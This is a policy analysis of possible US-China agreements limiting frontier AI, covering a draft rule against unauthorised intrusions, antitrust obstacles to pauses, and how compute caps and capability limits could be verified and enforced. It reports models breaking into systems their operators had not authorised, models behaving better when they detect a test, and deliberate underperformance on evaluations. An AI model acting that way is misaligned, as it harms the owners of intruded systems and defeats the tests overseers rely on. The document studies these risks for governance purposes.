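| Actor | Any lab in either country whose model can complete at least one of an agreed set of simulated network attacks from start to finish |
| Threshold | The model enters a computer that its operator has not authorised it to enter, even if it believes the computer is part of a simulation |
| Test | Before release, or before internal use with internet access, the lab gives the model 1,000 long tasks in a sealed network. Some machines would help it finish but are off limits. It passes if it enters none of them |
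| Consequence | After a failed test, the lab does not release the model or connect it to the internet. After a real intrusion, it also disconnects the model, tells both governments within 72 hours and repeats the test before reconnecting it |

A breach doesn't require damage, so the July incidents would have qualified. Washington could accept the rule more easily than a cap because labs could still train stronger models. The consequence of a breach is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic did voluntarily in July, though they did not have to pass a shared test before they resumed.

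A test with no intrusions would still leave considerable doubt. A model that intruded in 0.3% of tasks would have about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 of them without an intrusion. If a lab gave that model a million tasks a day, the model could cause about 3,000 intrusions daily. The lab would need roughly 300,000 runs without an intrusion to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 100,000. A model might also behave better because it realised it was being tested, a danger that the Beijing statement's line on deception addresses.

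The details of the test matter as much as the number of runs. When Shanghai AI Laboratory tested hacking ability in 2025, it gave each model one attempt at each exercise and stopped after 30 messages. A test that short could miss what an agent can do when it works for hours. Labs would have an incentive to ask for short tests, which are cheaper and easier to pass.

American and Chinese officials would object to different parts of the draft. Beijing would probably resist any test Americans had written, and could fairly ask for outside audits of the labs whose models caused the incidents. American labs would dislike telling the Chinese government about their security failures within three days. The two sides could compromise by having a lab report first to its own government, which would use the new incident channel only if the model had entered a system in the other country.

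The draft rule forbids only intrusions that the operator has not authorised, so a spy agency could still order a model to break into a foreign network. This is a large gap, but both governments would almost certainly reject a rule that restricted their intelligence services. The rule would also not cover attacks ordered by criminals, so the two countries would need separate limits on misuse.

Open-weight models would cause the hardest dispute. A Chinese lab could pass the test and publish its model, and someone else could then remove the safeguards that had helped it pass. Washington would probably want labs to delay publishing the weights of models with strong hacking abilities, as the London statement recommends, and Beijing would probably resist.

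Both sides might accept a short delay in releasing Chinese open-weight models. The five months between Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro gave some defenders time to prepare. While Chinese models remain behind, Washington could settle for a few extra weeks, and Beijing would lose little by agreeing. If a Chinese open-weight model became the best at hacking, defenders would need much longer to prepare, and Beijing could lose much more by waiting.

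## Could an agreement be checked and enforced?

A red line needs someone with the legal power to enforce it and a way for each side to find out if the other side's labs cross it. The need for legal power gets less attention, but it already limits what American labs can promise each other.

### Who can bind whom

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a joint pause could count as an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. A safety motive might not make the pause legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected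 an engineering association's defense that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs stop work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself, there is little risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal agreement among the labs, but it still works much like a joint restraint. A formal agreement carries the most risk. The commitments, notices and penalties that would keep labs to a pause are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement exists.

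On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the company's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present this as proof that the companies knew the risk and went ahead. The case may well fail, because executives who publicly call for a slowdown have not necessarily agreed to one. But the plaintiffs are asking for triple damages, and even a weak case could make a lab's lawyers cautious.

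The companies have little prospect of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar view in the administration. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also mostly opposed an exemption, and one said industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

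Many of the same experts wanted official guidance, though, and it would help labs. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and only began seeking comments on new ones in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). In the meantime, lawyers at AI companies can't confidently let researchers contact a rival about a security flaw in both companies' models, Just Security reports. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only released ones, and the International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that antitrust concerns may limit work on unreleased models. A lab can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter could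 probably cover joint testing and warnings about flaws, but it would be a weak basis for a pause because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He also thinks it is the least likely in the near term.

An agreement with a Chinese lab raises further problems. Under US export rules, sending controlled technical information to a foreign company can count as an export. Published research is generally exempt, so labs could exchange published tests, but an American lab might need a licence to show a Chinese one its training records or the details of an unpublished hacking test. In China, a 2017 law requires organisations to assist intelligence work, and the authorities could order a lab to break the agreement. A promise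 from DeepSeek or Moonshot is therefore unreliable without Beijing's consent. That consent could make it much more reliable, because Beijing already registers and tests the labs' models.

The United States has more of the leading labs than China, but its government has less legal power over what they train. Its framework for frontier models is voluntary, and its export controls have stopped releases but give it no obvious authority over training at home. A president could sign an agreement with Xi without Congress's approval, but the next president could drop it. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and courts usually can't enforce one against companies until Congress passes a law to implement it. China could reasonably ask for that law before accepting a limit on training.

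### Checking a limit on training runs

The size of a training run is the easiest feature of AI development to measure, because large runs need a lot of hardware. Suppose the two countries agreed that nobody would use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the limit in about a month, 10,000 would need more than nine months, and 1,000 would need about eight years. Inspectors could therefore ignore small users and look for thousands of chips that run for months.

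Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the job in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared computing was what the lab said it was, and that nobody is doing large amounts of undeclared computing. In practice this would take four steps:

| Step | What it can detect | What it can miss | What is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
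| Each side declares its chips and sites | Chips missing from sales and factory records | Smuggled chips and old chips with poor records | Sales records exist, but there is no shared register |
| Each side compares the declarations with satellite images and power use | Large undeclared data centres, and sites that use too much power | Smaller sites, and what the chips are computing | Satellite analysis exists, but shared power meters would need an agreement |
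| Inspectors check what the chips are doing | Forbidden training at a declared site | Training disguised as permitted work | Most of the equipment and methods need development |
| Inspectors investigate anything that doesn't fit | Hidden sites and false records | Cheating by a small and loyal group | Interviews, whistleblower schemes and intelligence work need little new technology |

**Declaring chips.** A few factories make nearly all advanced chips, so inspectors could count new ones as they leave the production line. Older chips are harder to find. If each side hid only 1.5% of its chips, as Plan A assumes, the hidden American chips would pose the greater danger, because American labs have far more computing power. On Epoch AI's estimates, 1.5% of Huawei's 2026 output equals about 13,000 H100s, which could reach the limit in seven months. The same share of Nvidia's output equals 345,000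 H100s, which could reach it in just over a week. Not all of Nvidia's chips stay in the United States, but Beijing would still have good reason to want a cap on the number of missing chips instead of the percentage.

**Satellite images.** Satellites can show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but they are much less useful for counting chips. Epoch AI's high estimate for Huawei's Horinger site was about four times its low estimate. A government could also hide a cluster of 10,000 H100s in an industrial area, because it would need roughly 14 megawatts, no more than many factories use. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger evidence.

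Checking the work is the most difficult step, and Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to do it. The chips could keep secure logs of their own activity. Separate devices could record the data that passes between chips. Or inspectors could measure a data centre's power use, estimate how much computing it did, and compare that with what the lab declared.

In the third method, inspectors would also repeat small, randomly chosen parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. If a lab had falsified 5% of the parts, checking 60 would give inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one false part. This works only if inspectors can recognize a false part when they repeat it. Chips don't always produce exactly the same result twice, and a lab might write code designed to pass the check.

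Both countries would also need to trust the equipment, and Beijing would hardly rely on logs from Nvidia's chips, or Washington on logs from Huawei's. Devices outside the chips are easier for both countries to examine, and engineers could add some versions to existing data centres.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would use measurements of power, heat and network traffic to check compliance, and would let the inspecting body limit how fast chips exchange data. Large training runs need chips to exchange data constantly, while running a finished model for customers needs less. But modern training makes the two harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the best ones, and producing those answers looks much like serving customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements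 About AI Development* (2025), also from the institute, warns that better methods of distributed training could let a country combine many clusters that inspectors had dismissed as individually too small.

Inspectors could investigate a suspicious site by visiting it and interviewing its staff. If a government refused, the other side could treat the refusal as a breach, which is roughly how nuclear inspectors' findings work. Whistleblowers may be the most useful source, since a secret frontier project would need many skilled people. But whistleblowers would face a much greater risk in China than in the United States.

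In July 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress. They listed remaining work on network devices, tamper-proof enclosures and small computing clusters that both countries could guard. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the US government set up a dedicated project to develop verification, including a defence contract with Nvidia. The government could do this without China's consent and without slowing any lab. If a government says it can't pause because it couldn't check whether the other side had paused, it has a particularly good reason to fund this work.

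Inspection also poses a security risk, because inspectors may learn how to copy the training runs they check. The inspection methods that reveal the least are among those that need the most development.

### How long a pause could last

Even good inspectors would have less time to catch a cheat as a pause went on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI but keep adding computing power. If the country that is behind secretly resumes improving its AI, the leading country has to discover this and respond before it loses its lead.

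In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help shrinks as the gap closes. Computing power doubles every six months, so after two years of the pause the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up, even though the gap in capability hadn't changed.

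A shorter response time requires closer monitoring, which costs more. Gan calculates that the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive when the response time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in the 19th month. If the two countries also did safety research that each could verify, the agreement could last until month 25. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to about month 32, and doubling the cost would make it unworkable from the start. None of these durations is close to the five-year pause that Gan takes from Plan A.

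The dates depend on invented payoffs and shouldn't be taken as forecasts, but the mechanism seems sound. Time runs out because both countries keep adding chips, so an agreement that also limited new chips could last longer. Gan's results also imply that a pause would be easier to police while China is behind. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

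### Why capability is harder to check

Many of the proposed red lines concern what a model can do, which inspectors have to check by testing the model rather than metering its power use. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as "imprecise, lacking in scientific rigour, and frequently off target". A test can show that a model has an ability but can't rule it out, because someone else might get a better result with more time, better tools or a little extra training.

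Models can also often distinguish tests from ordinary use. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models did so much better than chance, though less accurately than people, and models have improved a great deal since. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test could mislead inspectors without any help from its developer. A developer that wanted to cheat could also train a model to do badly on the tests the developer expected. Inspectors could partly counter this by retraining the model themselves to see whether hidden abilities appeared, but they would need the kind of access labs are least willing to give.

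Capping the size of training runs avoids these problems at first, but the cap gradually loses its effect. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, a run at the cap in two years would produce a model as capable as one from a run eight times as large today. The two countries would have to keep lowering the cap just to keep capability from rising.

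*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes restricting research itself. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep serving their existing models but could not work on more capable ones. The plan depends partly on the assumption that only a few people can advance the frontier and that they need computing power to test their ideas. A small group of experts would be fairly easy to monitor. But AI does a growing share of the research, so monitoring human experts would miss more and more of it. Automated research still needs chips, so chip inspections would become more important. Even so, checking what someone is researching is far more intrusive than counting hardware, and an algorithm is easy to hide because it can fit in a short file.

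Open-weight models are easier to test because foreign inspectors can download them, retrain them and run any test they like. But to prevent a dangerous release, they would need to examine the model while it was still secret.

### Nuclear tests and biological weapons

During the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union agreed to some limits that each could largely check from its own territory, and to others that neither could check at all.

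In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could detect such tests from far away, for instance from their radioactive debris. They left out underground tests, partly because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections they needed to tell small explosions from earthquakes. All three countries stopped testing in the atmosphere but continued underground, where the two superpowers carried out hundreds more tests. The treaty did much more to reduce fallout than to slow the arms race.

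A second treaty, signed in 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Both sides could detect the explosions, but measuring their size was harder. American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, but many seismologists thought differences in the rock had made Soviet tests look larger than they were. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty took effect two years later with provisions for on-site measurement.

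The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned a class of weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union had helped to draft it but secretly expanded its own weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A scientist who defected in 1989 told the British about much of the programme, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

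A cap on training runs is most like the 1974 treaty. The other side could probably notice a very large data centre from outside but would need much closer access to tell whether a run was slightly over the limit. A ban on dangerous research is more like the Biological Weapons Convention, because forbidden work can look like ordinary work and fit in a small building.

The Soviet case also shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers, since so many people kept that secret for so long. But the same government later accepted intrusive inspections. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites the 1987 treaty under which the Soviet Union and the United States let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. China has less experience with such inspections, and its current refusal to discuss a slowdown doesn't show what it would accept later.

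### Responding to a breach

Finding a breach is useful only if the other side can do something about it. Finke writes that most proposals rely on sanctions or the UN Security Council. Either country could veto Security Council action against it. Sanctions are more realistic, since the US could cut off chips and China could cut off minerals. But both already make these threats in their trade disputes, so a government accused of breaking an AI agreement could easily dismiss the charge as an excuse for trade pressure.

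The simplest response to a breach is to stop keeping the limit. In Gan's model this threat is believable, because the country that restarts development recovers its position. But restarting the race over a late report or an unexplained gap in a power log would do far more damage than the breach. For small breaches, the two countries could use the incident channel to demand an explanation, then require an inspection, and then suspend the site involved. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a study of earlier security agreements, both leave proportionate penalties to later research.

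Some researchers propose building enforcement into the chips. Each country would hold a digital key that the other's data centres needed to keep working, and could stop a forbidden project by withholding the key. This would be much faster than sanctions. It would also let either government shut down the other's AI industry during a dispute over Taiwan, so neither is likely to agree. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action, which would reduce the danger but slow the response.

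Finke assumes that such keys won't exist and that countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging example, because a government that expects to keep its cheating secret has little reason to worry about its reputation.

An agreement would also need a legal way out, or a government that changed its mind might cheat instead of leaving. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. He had in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up. The shorter estimates of the American lead are also about four months, so a Chinese withdrawal could leave Washington with very little warning. A longer notice period would be safer but harder for either government to accept.

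### Limits that self-interest can sustain

Some limits need much less inspection because neither side would gain by breaking them. The Center for American Progress argues that self-interest can replace trust in talks about loss of control, and the same reasoning applies to keeping a limit. Neither government wants terrorists to make a pandemic virus or its own labs to lose control of a model, so a country that broke limits meant to prevent these outcomes would endanger itself.

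This works less well for military limits, since a state falling behind might still automate its launch decisions. It works worst for limits on capability and pace, where a country could gain a great deal by cheating while the other complied. Gan finds that even when cooperation benefits both countries, mutual racing also remains stable, as in a stag hunt.

Self-interest also doesn't prevent carelessness. In July 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, though neither company wanted them to. A limit that nobody wants to break still needs tests and incident reports, mainly to catch mistakes.

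### What could be checked now

With present methods, the two countries could check some of the proposed red lines much better than others.

| Red line | Could the other side check it now? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A waiting period before publishing a model's weights | Yes, if it starts when the lab registers the model with both governments | The dates of registration and publication |
| No unauthorised intrusions by a lab's models | Partly | Victims' records and the lab's own reports |
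| No training runs far above an agreed size | Partly, at the largest sites | Chip sales, satellite images, power use and intelligence |
| A precise cap on the size of training runs | Not reliably | Workload checks that still need development |
| No models with a particular dangerous ability | Only after release, or with access to the unreleased model | Capability tests |
| No research on self-improving AI | No | Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence |
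| Human involvement in major military decisions | No | Mostly each government's word |

A waiting period before releasing open-weight models is the easiest commitment to check, because anyone can see when the weights are published. The American and Chinese governments could each confirm that the other's labs had waited the agreed number of days. They could not confirm that the labs had tested the model honestly and that it had passed, but the delay would still help defenders.

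A rule against intrusions is the next best candidate. Victims have reasons to investigate, and the attacked computers contain evidence that the lab can't erase. Investigators might have trouble proving which model was responsible, especially if thousands of people had copies of it, so the rule would work best for models that only the lab could run.

A limit on training runs could start high. If the two countries banned only runs at least ten times larger than any so far, a violator would probably need a data centre too large to hide. Such a limit would not slow anyone today, so it would be easier to agree to. It would also give both countries a reason to start exchanging the chip records and testing the devices they would need to trust a lower limit.
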